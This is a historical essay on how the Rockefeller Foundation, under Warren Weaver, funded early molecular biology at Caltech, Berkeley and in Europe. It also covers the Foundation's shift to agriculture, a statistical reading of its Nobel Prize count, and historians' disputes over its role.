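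By the time Delbrück returned to Caltech as a professor in 1947, the Foundation had supported him in two places and Beadle in at least two, and its fellowships had put both in contact with new collaborators. Their early success is therefore better evidence for supporting individuals as they moved than for concentrating money in one laboratory. Caltech deserves credit mainly for what happened after it brought them together.

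### Joining chemistry to biology

In 1946 Pauling and Beadle, the two heads of division, drew up a joint programme of research on the basic problems of biology and medicine. The seven-year grant gave both a reason to keep to the plan, and neither division had to absorb the other. The chemical research covered proteins, nucleic acids, enzymes and antibodies, and the biological research ranged from chemical genetics and viruses to some aspects of ecology. A programme this broad probably included much research that the two divisions would have done anyway.

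Caltech also planned to put the researchers next to one another. Norman Church, a local benefactor, had left it about $1 million towards a laboratory of chemical biology, to stand beside the existing chemistry and biology buildings and connect to both. The laboratory would probably cost closer to $2 million. Engineering and Science states that the money for construction would have to come from sources other than the new Rockefeller grant and the matching sum. The Foundation paid for laboratories at Oxford and Missouri, but at Caltech in these years it mainly funded salaries and research.

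The larger grants provided long-term support. Caltech could not attract the best professors without offering them tenure, which on average meant finding support for 15 to 25 years. Most federal grants lasted only a few years and were for specified work, so the institute did not dare rely on them for permanent appointments. It calculated that adding $3 million to its present funds would secure the programme for the necessary period. Spread evenly over 15 to 25 years, without interest, this would provide $120,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with the $100,000 a year Caltech was receiving from the Foundation. Caltech could also rely on the income for longer and move it between investigations. It had an incentive to make this argument because it was seeking matching gifts, but the problem of tenure was real.

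By the early 1950s the group was producing new methods as well as discoveries. Renato Dulbecco, who worked on viruses in the biology division, spread a weak suspension of virus over a sheet of animal cells. Each particle that infected a cell produced a small area of dead cells, so he could count the particles and breed a pure strain from any one of them. Delbrück's group had long done the same with viruses that attack bacteria. Caltech researchers used Dulbecco's technique to obtain the first genetically pure strains of all three types of polio virus.

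An experiment of 1958 owed even more to the mixture of departments. James Watson and Francis Crick had suggested that the two chains of DNA separate and that each serves as a pattern for a new partner. Matthew Meselson, who had been Pauling's student, and Franklin Stahl, a young biologist, grew bacteria on heavy nitrogen until all their DNA was heavy, then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. They spun the DNA in an ultracentrifuge, in a salt solution that sorted it by density. After one generation, all of it lay halfway between heavy and light. After two, half was still halfway between and half was light, as expected if Watson and Crick were right.

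Meselson and Stahl used two tools that Weaver had promoted in the 1930s, the ultracentrifuge and heavy nitrogen, but they credited the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a polio charity, and the National Institutes of Health with supporting their work. The Rockefeller Foundation had helped build the place where such an experiment was possible, but other funders were now paying for the experiments.

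### Stanley at Berkeley

Wendell Stanley seemed an equally good choice to lead the new biology. He had crystallised tobacco mosaic virus at the Rockefeller Institute in 1935, and he shared the 1946 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 1948 he moved to the University of California at Berkeley to set up a virus laboratory and an independent department of biochemistry. Biochemists there had previously worked under medicine and agriculture.

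*Wendell Stanley's dream of a free-standing biochemistry department* (Creager, 1996) describes how Stanley raised the money. Large-scale federal funds for biomedical research were not yet available, so he appealed to the state of California, promising national prominence in the life sciences and virus research of use to farmers and public health officials. California's economy was growing fast after the war, and fighting viral disease was an attractive cause during the Cold War. Weaver and his officer William Loomis shared Stanley's hopes for Berkeley. In 1950 Loomis had little doubt that Stanley would "drive his dream through to completion" and make the university pre-eminent in biochemistry as well as physics.

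Stanley failed to bring Berkeley's biochemists together. Those who had made themselves valuable to other departments did not want to leave them to join him. Many also disagreed with his plan to organise the new biochemistry around viruses, since they had good problems in metabolism and other subjects that did not require a virus. Both researchers and Foundation officers complained that he lacked scientific imagination, which made it hard for him to lead people who already had reputations of their own. The department became first-rate only after it was free of him, and Berkeley soon established a separate department of molecular biology.

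The virus laboratory did much better. In 1955 Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Robley Williams took tobacco mosaic virus apart and rebuilt infectious particles from its protein and its ribonucleic acid (RNA). Soon afterwards Fraenkel-Conrat and researchers in Germany each showed that the RNA alone could cause infection, which was strong evidence that it carried the virus's hereditary information. Stanley was therefore a poor choice to found a department, but not necessarily to head a laboratory.

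Berkeley is only partly a test of the Foundation's policy because so much of the backing came from the state. It does show that Weaver's officers could badly misjudge a leader, even one whose scientific work they knew well. Stanley asked his colleagues to give up their own departments and accept his choice of experimental material, whereas the chemists and biologists at Caltech had kept their departments and chosen their own material.

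### The arrival of federal money

García Deister (2011), following the historian Susan Wright, notes that private foundations remained the main patrons of biology until 1945. This changed quickly after the war. The National Institutes of Health took over some wartime medical research contracts in 1946, and in 1947 it awarded just over $4 million in research grants, about twice Weaver's annual budget in the early 1930s. By 1957 its grants had passed $100 million a year.

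Other agencies were growing too. The Office of Naval Research began supporting university science in 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for research with radioactive isotopes. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, and its budget grew from $225,000 in its first year to $40 million by 1957. The physical sciences still got the most federal money, largely because of nuclear physics and defence, but biology received far more than a private foundation could match.

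In 1951 Weaver presented a plan to redirect the Foundation's money from molecular biology to other purposes. CSPO says that federal funds had displaced the Foundation's against his advice and "fervent desire". The Rockefeller Archive Center calls him the architect of the withdrawal. Both accounts may be right, since he could regret the government's dominance and still conclude that the Foundation should fund other work. He was willing to work with the new federal funders, and served as a director of the National Science Foundation.

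### From biology to agriculture

Weaver wanted the Foundation to concentrate on agriculture. The division had already begun this work in 1943 in Mexico, where its own scientists worked with the government to improve maize, wheat and other crops. Norman Borlaug joined them the following year and bred wheat resistant to rust, a fungal disease. The Foundation later opened similar programmes in Colombia, Chile and India. By 1953 Weaver was running a division of "Natural Sciences and Agriculture", and agriculture received about a third of all the money he administered between 1932 and 1959.

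The usual explanation of the withdrawal, that government money pushed the Foundation out of biology and into agriculture, fits the dates only partly. The Foundation must have had other reasons for its first steps into agriculture, because the National Institutes of Health had hardly any grants to give when the Mexican programme began. Federal competition may better explain why the Foundation's agricultural work grew so much after 1951.

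Weaver also argued that agriculture would put molecular biology to use against hunger, and the Foundation kept the new programme in the natural sciences division for that reason. But plant breeders in the 1940s and 1950s had little use for the structures of proteins. Borlaug crossed plants and selected the best offspring, methods that depended on older genetics. The Foundation did not make serious use of molecular techniques in crops until its rice programme of 1984. The move to agriculture may well have been right on humanitarian grounds, but at the time it was much more of a change in direction than Weaver's argument implied.

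The new work changed how the Foundation operated as well as what it paid for. In Mexico, and in a programme on viruses that began in the mid-1950s, it employed its own scientists and ran its own experiments. By 1957 field work on viruses took 26 per cent of the Foundation's money for biological and medical research, the same share as research grants.

### What continued after 1951

In effect, the Rockefeller Foundation decided in 1951 to reduce its programme in experimental biology, and the reduction took many years. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the programme from 1933 to 1951, but the largest grant to Caltech came in 1954. In his 1958 essay for the Foundation, Weaver wrote that the programme adopted in 1933 had continued ever since, and said only that the Foundation had "curtailed certain aspects" of its biology in the United States.

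The 1954 grant looks like a parting gift, since it offered Caltech long-term security but left the institute to find other donors for half of the money. Pauling could already attract such donors. TIME's *Genes & Mental Defectives* reported that the Ford Foundation had promised him $450,000 over five years to investigate whether faulty molecules also caused mental deficiency. That was $90,000 a year, nearly as much as the Rockefeller grant had provided for both departments.

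The Foundation moved its other support abroad. In its 1958 report it listed 17 principal grants for general biology, genetics, biochemistry and biophysics, of which only three went to American organisations. One of those three was for the Cold Spring Harbor symposia, which the Foundation had supported since the 1930s. Oxford received money for crystallography, Brussels for electron microscopy and chemical embryology, and Lund, Pavia, London and São Paulo for genetics. The policy was reasonable if the aim was to make a difference, because laboratories in Finland or Brazil had far fewer other sources of funding than those in California.

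### Whether it should have left

The case for leaving is that the Foundation could no longer add much. Another $2 million a year had been a large sum in American biology in 1933, but by 1957 it was less than 2 per cent of the grants from the National Institutes of Health alone. Weaver had used the same reasoning in the 1930s to stay out of most nutrition research. By the 1950s molecular biology could also attract money easily, while crop research in poor countries could not, and food was at least as urgent a problem as the structure of proteins.

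The case against the Foundation's withdrawal is that public agencies did not fund quite the same work. Caltech wanted Rockefeller money for speculative work in its early stages and for important subjects that were out of fashion. Kohler thinks public funders usually either had practical aims or lacked the "keen and discriminating vision" that Weaver brought to his choices. CSPO notes that historians have also accused the Foundation of failing to sustain promising lines of research.

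Kohler's judgement is too harsh on the government. The National Institutes of Health paid for a great deal of basic research, including the experiment by Meselson and Stahl, and one of its own scientists, Marshall Nirenberg, began to decipher the genetic code in 1961. The institutes' panels of scientists also provided an outside check that Weaver's programme had never had. But public money was open to political pressure. In the early 1950s the Public Health Service cut off its support for Pauling because of his left-wing politics, and colleagues then obtained money for much of the same work by applying without his name. A private foundation could ignore such pressure more easily, so the Rockefeller Foundation's continued support at Caltech was worth more than the sum alone suggests.

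*The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy* (Abir-Am, 2010) describes the withdrawal as a failure to adapt. Between the wars the Foundation had been in "solitary splendor", supporting science in more than 20 European countries when the United States government was isolationist and many European governments were bankrupt. It chose both promising people and which fields to develop. After 1945 governments took on this work, and in Abir-Am's account the Foundation was reduced to a "me too" agenda in the 1950s before it gave up its part in international science policy altogether.

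She argues persuasively that the Foundation's influence had depended heavily on the absence of rivals. Weaver's methods had hardly changed by 1954, but a grant that once determined whether a laboratory could enter a field now mostly made its existing work more secure. "Me too" is a less fair description of the agricultural programme, which had few rivals when it began in Mexico. A foundation of the same size might have kept a distinct role in biology by specialising in what the agencies avoided, such as long appointments, unfashionable subjects and scientists in political trouble. The Caltech grant of 1954 did some of this, but Weaver did not make it the basis of a new programme.

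## The Foundation's own accounts and the Nobel Prize count, 1958–1970

In a 1958 essay reviewing his programme for the Rockefeller Foundation, Weaver declined to say what the money had achieved and thought it foolish to try to measure the results. He called each research grant "an experiment without a control", since nobody can know what would have happened without it. He hoped only that the Foundation had been a useful part of a larger movement, but by 1970 he was claiming a good deal more. The 1958 essay also contains the programme's fullest financial accounts.

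### How much the Foundation spent on biology

From the start of 1932 to the end of 1958, the Foundation appropriated $88.3 million for what Weaver called the "Experimental Biology Program". The name is misleading, because 32 per cent of the money went to agriculture, 5.5 per cent to the Foundation's own virus research, and 4 per cent to exceptional projects, including a giant cyclotron for the physicist Ernest Lawrence and the completion of the Palomar telescope. Biology received $48.9 million, or about $1.8 million a year. That is 55 per cent of the total, although a chart in the essay that gives these figures shows 52.9 per cent. Excluding agriculture and virus research, which both started late, biology's share was between 85 and 90 per cent.

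In his 1970 autobiography, which Rees quotes, Weaver put the grants in his experimental biology programme at "roughly ninety million dollars". This must be the larger total, which includes about $40 million spent outside biology, mostly on crops.

Over the same period the Foundation appropriated more than $134 million for medicine and public health, so biology received at most 22 per cent of the money for science and medicine combined. Biology's share of the Foundation's whole budget must have been lower, because the Foundation also funded the social sciences and the humanities.

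Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), gives a much smaller figure. She puts spending on the molecular biology programme in the United States between 1932 and 1959 at about $25 million, which she describes as more than a quarter of the Foundation's spending on biology outside medicine. Since $25 million is 28 per cent of $88.3 million, she and Weaver were probably using the same total. The simplest explanation for the gap between her $25 million and his $48.9 million is that she left out grants to other countries. However, Weaver's accounts also allow another explanation, because he assigned only about $25.5 million of the biology money to particular disciplines:

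| Heading in Weaver's accounts | Amount | Share of the $48.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Basic support for biology as a whole | $23.4 million | 48% |
| Biology, in eight branches | $11.1 million | 23% |
| Biology and chemistry (by subtraction) | $10.7 million | 22% |
| Biology and physics | $3.3 million | 7% |
| Biology and mathematics | $0.5 million | 1% |

These accounts list "molecular biology" as one of eight branches of biology, alongside cytology, ecology, embryology, histology, genetics, microbiology and physiology. Weaver says that genetics and physiology received the most emphasis among these, so molecular biology under that name must have received well under $11 million. The Foundation could have spent anything from a few million dollars to $88 million on molecular biology, depending on what one counts. The best figure for the programme described in this history is $48.9 million,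 but much of that paid for ordinary physiology, genetics and biochemistry.

### Few laboratories or many?

Weaver did not publish totals for each institution, but some of the largest grants are on record. Caltech received about $2.7 million, or nearly 6 per cent of the biology money, and the University of Chicago received $1.5 million as endowment in 1938, or 3 per cent. With the 1939 grants to Johns Hopkins and Stanford, the four universities received at least $4.9 million, or 10 per cent. That seems a small share if, as popular accounts sometimes suggest, Weaver made the field by backing a small set of laboratories.

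This is a minimum, because all four received other grants. The true share could be much higher, since nearly half the money was basic support and Weaver made broad grants to biologists at Caltech, Chicago, Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even if these five universities had received half of all the basic support, it would have given them only 24 per cent of the biology money. In the 1920s, by contrast, nine institutions received 98 per cent of the General Education Board's money for natural science, and three grants made up about two thirds of the International Education Board's.

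The European grants were often small. *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline*, Breidenbach's survey of Nobel laureates with Rockefeller support, gives sums for several of Weaver's best-known recipients. Arne Tiselius's institute in Uppsala received $210,000 in later grants, Hans Krebs $181,530 over thirty years, and Max Perutz's laboratory in Cambridge $72,000. Dorothy Hodgkin's laboratory in Oxford received $16,400 between 1949 and 1955. Together these grants came to about $480,000, or 1 per cent of what the Foundation spent on biology.

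Weaver also spread the money geographically. Subtracting the other regions in his chart from the $88.3 million leaves a little under half for the United States, compared with about 70 per cent of Rockefeller spending on natural science before 1932. Much of this change came from the agricultural work in Latin America, so the United States probably received more than half of the biology money.

The phrase "a small set of laboratories" is therefore inaccurate. Weaver gave most of the natural sciences money to biology, but he spread it over at least sixteen branches of biology and a large number of laboratories. It is harder to show from the accounts that he concentrated the money on particular techniques. The heading for biology and physics, which covers instruments, radiation and the study of molecular structure, received only 7 per cent, though some grants for physical instruments probably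 fell under chemistry. Weaver's choice of projects does show a strong preference for physical and chemical techniques, but much of the money paid for general support and the training of researchers.

In the early 1950s Weaver concentrated the funding somewhat more. As the American programme shrank, he gave about half a dozen groups, departments or universities what he called "definitive final grants". He also gave a larger number of outstanding scientists flexible support for five or seven years. They could choose how to use the money and could draw up to about 50 per cent more than the annual average in any one year. Unspent money stayed with them, so they had no reason to waste it before a deadline. Weaver compared these grants to mortar that holds separate bricks together, since they could keep a laboratory steady as short-term grants began and ended.

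### Where the Nobel count came from

Weaver was already interested in Nobel Prizes in 1958, but he treated them cautiously. He wrote that a list of titled recipients was "not very significant" in itself, because a foundation that only wanted to support famous people could pick them from an almanac. He was prouder of having supported people long before they were famous. His example was an unnamed biochemist who had won the prize 22 years after his first Foundation grant. This was probably the Swede Hugo Theorell, who received a Rockefeller fellowship in 1933 and the prize in 1955.

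By 1970 Weaver had a larger set of cases. According to Rees, he reported in his autobiography that George Beadle had identified eighteen Nobel laureates between 1954 and 1965 who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology. Fifteen of them had received help from the Foundation, on average more than nineteen years before the prize. The count probably first appeared in Beadle's essay on foundations and modern biology, which he wrote for a book that Weaver published in 1967. Beadle was not a neutral judge, since he had received the Foundation's support from early in his career and won the prize in 1958, which almost certainly made him one of the fifteen.

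Weaver's own claims for the Foundation grew over the same years. In 1970 he wrote that its support had been "vital in encouraging and accelerating and even in initiating" molecular biology, and that redirecting its science programme was the most important thing he had ever done. The Philanthropy Roundtable later went further, crediting the Foundation with establishing the field "almost singlehandedly". That is hard to believe, because the Foundation usually supplied, in Weaver's words, "only a part, and often a small part" of a laboratory's money.

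Later accounts often say that the Foundation's scientists won fifteen of eighteen prizes, but Beadle was counting people. Rees does not name the eighteen people, but the prize lists for those years yield one plausible set: Linus Pauling, Vincent du Vigneaud, Alexander Todd, Frederick Sanger, Beadle, Edward Tatum, Joshua Lederberg, Severo Ochoa, Arthur Kornberg, Perutz, John Kendrew, Francis Crick, James Watson, Maurice Wilkins, Dorothy Hodgkin, François Jacob, André Lwoff and Jacques Monod. Together they won ten prizes. Beadle may have had other names in mind, since Theorell and the chemist Melvin Calvin would also fit.

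The meaning of "assistance" is as uncertain as the list. A one-year fellowship counts the same as decades of support. It is also unclear whether a scientist counts if the grant went to the head of the laboratory. Crick and Watson worked alongside Perutz, whose laboratory had Rockefeller money, and Wilkins belonged to John Randall's group at King's College London, which the Foundation also supported. Whether these three men count could depend on how strictly "assistance" is defined.

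Breidenbach's longer list shows how much such rules matter. He found 61 laureates with Rockefeller support, 47 of whom received it before their prizes, but he combined the Foundation with the separate Rockefeller Institute. He included Lederberg because Lederberg became president of Rockefeller University twenty years after his prize, and he mentioned only a seat on the institute's board for du Vigneaud. He omitted Pauling and Beadle, two of the scientists Weaver's division had supported most heavily.

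### Gilliam's argument

*A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*, an essay by Eric Gilliam, describes how the Foundation "helped bootstrap" molecular biology. Gilliam points out that Weaver concentrated on the field at least fifteen years before the discovery of the double helix, and that scientists who moved into it in the mid-1940s still thought they were gambling with their careers. He also cites the count of fifteen out of eighteen, but as prizes rather than people.

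Gilliam argues that the Foundation chose scientists early in their careers, not once they were already successful and easy to pick. Scientists of that period often won the prize in their mid-to-late forties, so if the Foundation had helped them nineteen years earlier, it must have found them in their twenties. He also cites Weaver's second success, in agriculture with the "miracle rice" of the 1960s, as evidence that Weaver was not just lucky.

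Gilliam is roughly right about age. Krebs, Theorell, Perutz, Dorothy Hodgkin and Monod were between about 25 and 33 when they first received Rockefeller support, and they won their prizes at an average age of 52. But a young scientist can already have a strong reputation. In 1932, the year before his first Rockefeller grant, Krebs had discovered how the liver makes urea, and Pauling was a well-known professor of 33 when Weaver turned him towards haemoglobin.

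The agricultural example is weaker because it is better evidence of the Foundation's ability to run a long programme with its own staff than of Weaver's skill at choosing scientists. George Harrar had directed the programme from the start, and the rice came from an institute that the Rockefeller and Ford foundations set up around 1960, after Weaver had retired. The comparison should also include Weaver's failures, such as meteorology, which he funded on a modest scale in the 1930s. He could not persuade the trustees to make it a regular programme, and later called it "a much less successful venture".

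### Could fifteen out of eighteen be chance?

The count is impressive only if the Foundation supported a much smaller share of leading scientists in general. Let p be the share of all plausible candidates who had its support. If the support made no difference and the officers had no special skill at choosing, the expected number of supported laureates would be 18p. The chance of fifteen or more supported laureates would be the sum, for k from 15 to 18, of C(18, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁸⁻ᵏ, where C(18, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from eighteen.

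| Share of candidates with support | Expected among 18 laureates | Chance of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.4 | About 1 in 230,000 |
| 50% | 9.0 | About 1 in 265 |
| 60% | 10.8 | About 1 in 30 |
| 70% | 12.6 | About 1 in 6 |
| 80% | 14.4 | About 1 in 2 |

The Nobel Prize count is almost exactly what one would expect if the Foundation supported 80 per cent of the leading laboratories, but it would be extraordinary if the Foundation supported 30 per cent.

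These odds make the count look stronger than it is because the laureates were not independent cases. Beadle and Tatum worked together, as did Perutz and Kendrew, and Jacob, Lwoff and Monod were all at the Pasteur Institute. Suppose the eighteen amounted to ten independent groups, eight of which had support. If half of all such groups had support, the chance of eight or more of the ten having it would be about 1 in 18, rather than 1 in 265.

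There seems to be no published estimate of the true share, only indirect evidence. In 1958 Weaver wrote that the Foundation had some association with "essentially all" of the advances he described, but he had chosen advances that fitted his programme. Rees notes that the division's budget was a large percentage of all the research money available in the United States in 1932. About 1,400 people held the Foundation's fellowships in natural science and agriculture between 1932 and 1958. Since the Foundation was prominent and even a small grant counted as assistance, the share among established American laboratories in these fields was probably closer to 80 per cent than to 30. It may have been lower in Europe, where some governments also paid for research.

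The answer also depends on who counts as a candidate. Most leading laboratories of 1935 may have had Rockefeller money, but most able young chemists and biologists did not. If the candidates are everyone in their twenties who might later have won the prize, p is far below 30 per cent and the count looks remarkable again. But young scientists were much more likely to make prize-winning discoveries if they already worked in a leading laboratory, so much of the officers' apparent skill could come from visiting the right places. A proper test of Weaver's judgement would require a list of the people working in those laboratories at the time, including those now forgotten.

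### Good choices or useful money?

Even a share of 30 per cent would not show that the money caused the discoveries. Suppose the Foundation supports 30 of 100 laboratories, and scientists in those 30 later win fifteen prizes while scientists in the other 70 win three. That is one prize for every two supported laboratories and one for every 23 of the others, a twelvefold difference.

The count of fifteen prizes does not show how many resulted from the grants, because Weaver's staff spent years trying to find the best people. If they succeeded, the same 30 laboratories might have won all fifteen with other funding. The grants might also have accounted for three of the prizes, or for all of them. The count would be strong evidence that grants produce prizes if the officers had chosen the 30 names at random.

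Selecting good scientists is still an achievement, but a funder adds little if it only picks people who would have succeeded without it. To make a difference, it has to choose people who would otherwise have lacked money, or give them something that other funders would not. The Nobel count does not distinguish these scientists from those who would have found another patron.

Testimony from recipients is more direct evidence on this point. In 1967 Max Delbrück told Weaver that without the Foundation's support from 1937 to the mid-1940s he "would hardly have been able to make my contributions to biology". Delbrück was writing to a man who had helped him for years, and he may have underestimated his other chances. But his claim is specific, and believable given how long the Foundation supported him. Rees considers it one of the scientists' most persuasive comments. Delbrück is not in the Nobel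 count, because he won his prize in 1969.

### What the nineteen years add

The long interval between first support and the prize rules out the possibility that the Foundation built an impressive list by funding people just before or after they won. But the Foundation did not necessarily recognise their talent nineteen years before anyone else, because the Nobel committees were slow. Beadle and Tatum published their main result in 1941 and waited seventeen years for the prize. The time between first support and the discovery is a more useful measure.

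For five laureates, Breidenbach gives a date of first Rockefeller support that can be set beside an important result. Krebs won just before Beadle's period, but his case illustrates the same point:

| Laureate | First support | Important result | Prize | Years to result | Years to prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Krebs | 1933 | Citric acid cycle, 1937 | 1953 | 4 | 20 |
| Hugo Theorell | 1933 | Purified oxidation enzyme, 1934 | 1955 | 1 | 22 |
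| Max Perutz | 1939 | Method for solving protein structures, 1953 | 1962 | 14 | 23 |
| Dorothy Hodgkin | 1940 | Structure of penicillin, 1945 | 1964 | 5 | 24 |
| Jacques Monod | 1936 | Theory of gene regulation, 1961 | 1965 | 25 | 29 |

On average, these scientists received the prize almost 24 years after their first support, but produced the result after only about ten. Five cases are too few to give a reliable average for the fifteen, and choosing different results would change the figures. Hodgkin's interval, for example, would rise from five years to seventeen if one used the structure of vitamin B12, which her group reported in 1957. Still, much of the nineteen years was probably spent waiting for recognition after the work was done.

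A long interval can also mean that the support had little to do with the discovery. Monod's 25-year interval began with a visit to Caltech in 1936, and it is hard to say how much that visit contributed to his work in Paris around 1960. Pauling received his prize twenty years after the haemoglobin grant, but it was largely for research on chemical bonds that he had begun before Weaver asked him to study biology.

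Perutz is a better example of what early support could do. Germany had just annexed his native Austria, his family were refugees, and he had no money to continue his research. The Foundation supported him as a research assistant from 1939 to 1945, when he was many years from solving a protein's structure, and later helped to equip his laboratory. Without this support, he might have had to give up the haemoglobin problem. The average gives his six years of support the same weight as Monod's visit.

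## Historians' dispute over credit and purpose, 1976–2011

Until the mid-1970s, most published accounts of Weaver's programme came from the Foundation's officers and the scientists they had supported. Historians then began studying the Foundation's files and disagreed about what they found. Robert Kohler argued in 1976 that Weaver had created a new way of managing science. In 1982 Pnina Abir-Am replied that the Foundation had done much less for molecular biology than most historians believed, and four historians answered her in *Social Studies of Science*. In 1993 Lily Kay focused more on the programme's purpose.

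### Kohler's "manager of science"

Kohler argues that the choice of biology and the creation of Weaver's job had separate causes. He thinks the choice of field was largely an accident of who held the post. During the reorganisation of 1928, a proposed division of agriculture and forestry survived almost to the end, and David Edsall's advice apparently tipped the balance against it. Another possible direction was Edwin Embree's programme in human biology, which covered human genetics, brain research and "racial biology", and included a large grant to the biologist Raymond Pearl for work on mammalian genetics and racial hybrids. The reorganisation ended it. In October 1930 Herman Spoehr, Weaver's predecessor, sketched a third programme in the basic sciences behind farming and forestry, centred on photosynthesis, enzymes and vitamins. If Spoehr had stayed, his division might have become the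 leading patron of plant biochemistry.

Kohler uses the term "manager of science" for someone who sets priorities for a whole area of research, looks for its weak points and finds people to strengthen them, without supervising the work in detail. Companies such as Kodak and General Electric already had research directors, but they ran their companies' own laboratories, while Weaver oversaw scientists employed by other institutions.

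Other Americans had tried to organise academic science nationally and failed. The astronomer George Ellery Hale wanted the National Research Council to distribute government money to individual scientists, but he would accept little accountability in return, and the government preferred its own bureaux. In the 1930s a Science Advisory Board could not settle what scientists and a federal patron owed each other. Kohler thinks the Foundation did better because it understood universities and represented neither the government nor the scientific profession. He also gives much of the credit to Raymond Fosdick, who protected Weaver from the trustees' changes of mood. But Walter Fletcher did a similar job at Britain's Medical Research Council around the same time, so the role did not depend on a private foundation.

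Kohler's evidence for Weaver's effect on science comes mainly from biochemistry. When Weaver proposed surveys of his fields in October 1938, he put biochemistry first and genetics second. He wanted two overlapping studies of biochemistry, one by a biochemist and one by an organic chemist. Kohler believes that Weaver's grants changed the direction of biochemistry by bringing in outsiders with new techniques. In 1976, however, he left the detailed study of these effects for later work and relied largely on the list of people who received grants. That list shows what Weaver wanted biochemistry to become, but not how far biochemists outside the programme changed their work.

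Kohler developed the argument in his 1991 book, *Partners in Science*. In his view, Weaver wanted to help individuals who worked across disciplines, and to build the projects, schools and networks in which they could do so. The philosopher of science García Deister quotes the book in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011) to show that Kohler did not think Weaver's main aim was to solve particular problems.

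### Abir-Am's technology-transfer thesis

Abir-Am attacked a standard view among historians that the Foundation's policy of the 1930s played a central part in the rise of molecular biology in the 1960s. According to García Deister's summary, Abir-Am accepted that the Foundation was one of the steadiest funders of this kind of biology between 1930 and 1960, but denied that this made it important to the emergence of the discipline.

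In her account, the Foundation's actual role was technology transfer. It paid carefully selected scientists, usually with some talent for administration, to apply instruments and methods from physics and chemistry to biological problems. This idea is now widely accepted, and the Rockefeller Archive Center uses the same term for the programme's rationale.

Abir-Am also called this process the "colonisation" of biology by physics, because the physicists brought authority as well as instruments. Physics had more prestige than biology, a physical scientist ran the division, and a new technique could produce the quick, visible progress that a patron wanted. Some of Kohler's evidence supports her, since he reports that some physical scientists turned to biology and psychology during the Depression partly to restore their standing and keep their research going.

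A discipline also needs posts, journals and people who consider themselves its members. Abir-Am argued that molecular biology acquired these after the Second World War, under different political conditions, when governments had become the main patrons. In her view, the Foundation had sped up the study of life at the molecular level but had not built the discipline. She returned to the subject in a 2002 article.

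The history of the instruments supports her on timing. Rheinberger (2012) writes in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* that only a few places could build and operate these machines in the 1930s. The knowledge needed to run them was local, so researchers had to travel to use them, and the machines did not spread widely until the late 1950s. The Foundation's grants therefore created scattered centres of expertise, but not yet a discipline.

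But those centres trained people. Rheinberger credits the Foundation with a vital role in "setting the stage" by paying for fellowships and conferences and helping refugee scientists to settle. Max Delbrück and Max Perutz, who both later led important groups in molecular biology, depended on its money early in their careers. Abir-Am is right that the Foundation did not establish the institutes of the 1960s, but it had supported some of the people who were ready to run them.

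### The institute that Needham did not get

Abir-Am's main case is an application that the Foundation turned down. Joseph Needham was a Cambridge biochemist who studied embryos. According to the encyclopedia entry *Needham, Joseph*, he wrote his three-volume *Chemical Embryology* (1931) partly to reconcile mechanism with organicism, the view that biologists cannot understand a living thing without studying how its parts are organised. From 1932 he and some friends met as the Theoretical Biology Club. Its members included the philosopher of biology Joseph Woodger, the embryologist Conrad Waddington, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch (Witkowski, *Optimistic analysis*, 1987).

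Needham and Waddington's most exciting problem was to identify the chemical signal that the "organizer", a small piece of embryonic tissue, seemed to give off. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold had moved this tissue from one newt embryo to another, and the second embryo began to form an extra body around it.

The group asked the Foundation to support an institute in Cambridge where its members could work together. A three-page typescript titled *Concrete memorandum forwarded to the Rockefeller Foundation, June 16th, 1935, J.N* (1935) survives from the negotiations. Its section on "crystal physics applied to biology" shows that the group planned to use X-ray crystallography. Frederick Gowland Hopkins, the Nobel laureate who headed biochemistry at Cambridge, dealt with the Foundation on the group's behalf.

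The application fitted Weaver's aims unusually well because it combined mathematics, physics and chemistry with a central problem in biology. In 1934 Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) had taken the first clear X-ray photograph of a protein crystal, by keeping the crystal wet. Yet the Foundation refused to pay for the institute.

Timing is the simplest of several plausible reasons for the refusal. The trustees had barred large projects in December 1934, six months before the memorandum, and an institute was the kind of commitment they wanted to avoid.

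The applicants also lacked academic standing. *The conquest of vitalism or the eclipse of organicism* (2013), a study of the club and its later influence, cites Abir-Am's work on how marginal its members were. They held unusual political, philosophical and scientific views, and some had insecure academic posts. The Foundation expected universities to share the cost of its projects, so it had reason to worry about an institute built around people whose universities had made them few commitments.

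Politics may have counted against them, since Needham and Bernal were both on the left. Other historians have suggested that leftist politics also hurt organicism's acceptance. *The conquest of vitalism* argues against this that the geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and H. J. Muller were also well-known leftists but did not lose support for their more reductionist biology. Politics alone is therefore a weak explanation, though a cautious patron may still have disliked radical politics combined with radical science.

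There were good scientific reasons for caution as well. Needham, Waddington and the Belgian embryologist Jean Brachet reported in 1936 that even methylene blue, a common dye, could produce some of the organizer's effects. If so many substances worked, it would be very hard to find the one the embryo used. Weaver correctly thought the chemical study of embryos would not produce important advances for some time. Biologists identified the main signalling proteins only in the 1990s.

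The Foundation's next decisions give Abir-Am some support. It funded Wrinch individually, and in 1939 it began to pay for protein crystallography at Cambridge by supporting Perutz, who had started his work under Bernal. By then Bernal had left, and the new head of the physics laboratory was Lawrence Bragg, who had won a Nobel Prize at 25. The place and the technique were the same, but the Foundation was now dealing with an eminent director. It was also considering a research assistant's salary, which was a much easier decision than whether to fund a new institute.

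The Foundation's refusal to fund Needham's institute is better evidence of whom it trusted than of whether it built molecular biology. The institute would have concentrated on embryos and the organisation of living things, while the discipline of the 1960s grew up largely around genes, bacteria and viruses. The refusal may therefore have prevented a different molecular biology from developing. *The conquest of vitalism* argues that organicism survived anyway, and that its persuasiveness depended at least as much on the status and cohesion of its supporters' networks as on the quality of their ideas. If so, an institute might have helped organicism a good deal.

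### The replies of 1984

Edward Yoxen doubted that technology transfer was central to the programme. In a 1982 essay he had already argued that the Foundation tried to direct research by selecting problems, experimental systems and methods together. As García Deister explains his view, the officers looked for measurable processes common to all organisms and organised their grants around them. As a result, once biologists had described a problem in terms of molecules, they accepted only explanations in terms of molecules. Yoxen thought this produced a scientific "establishment" that put large resources into narrowly defined projects and taught its members to treat living matter as something to manipulate.

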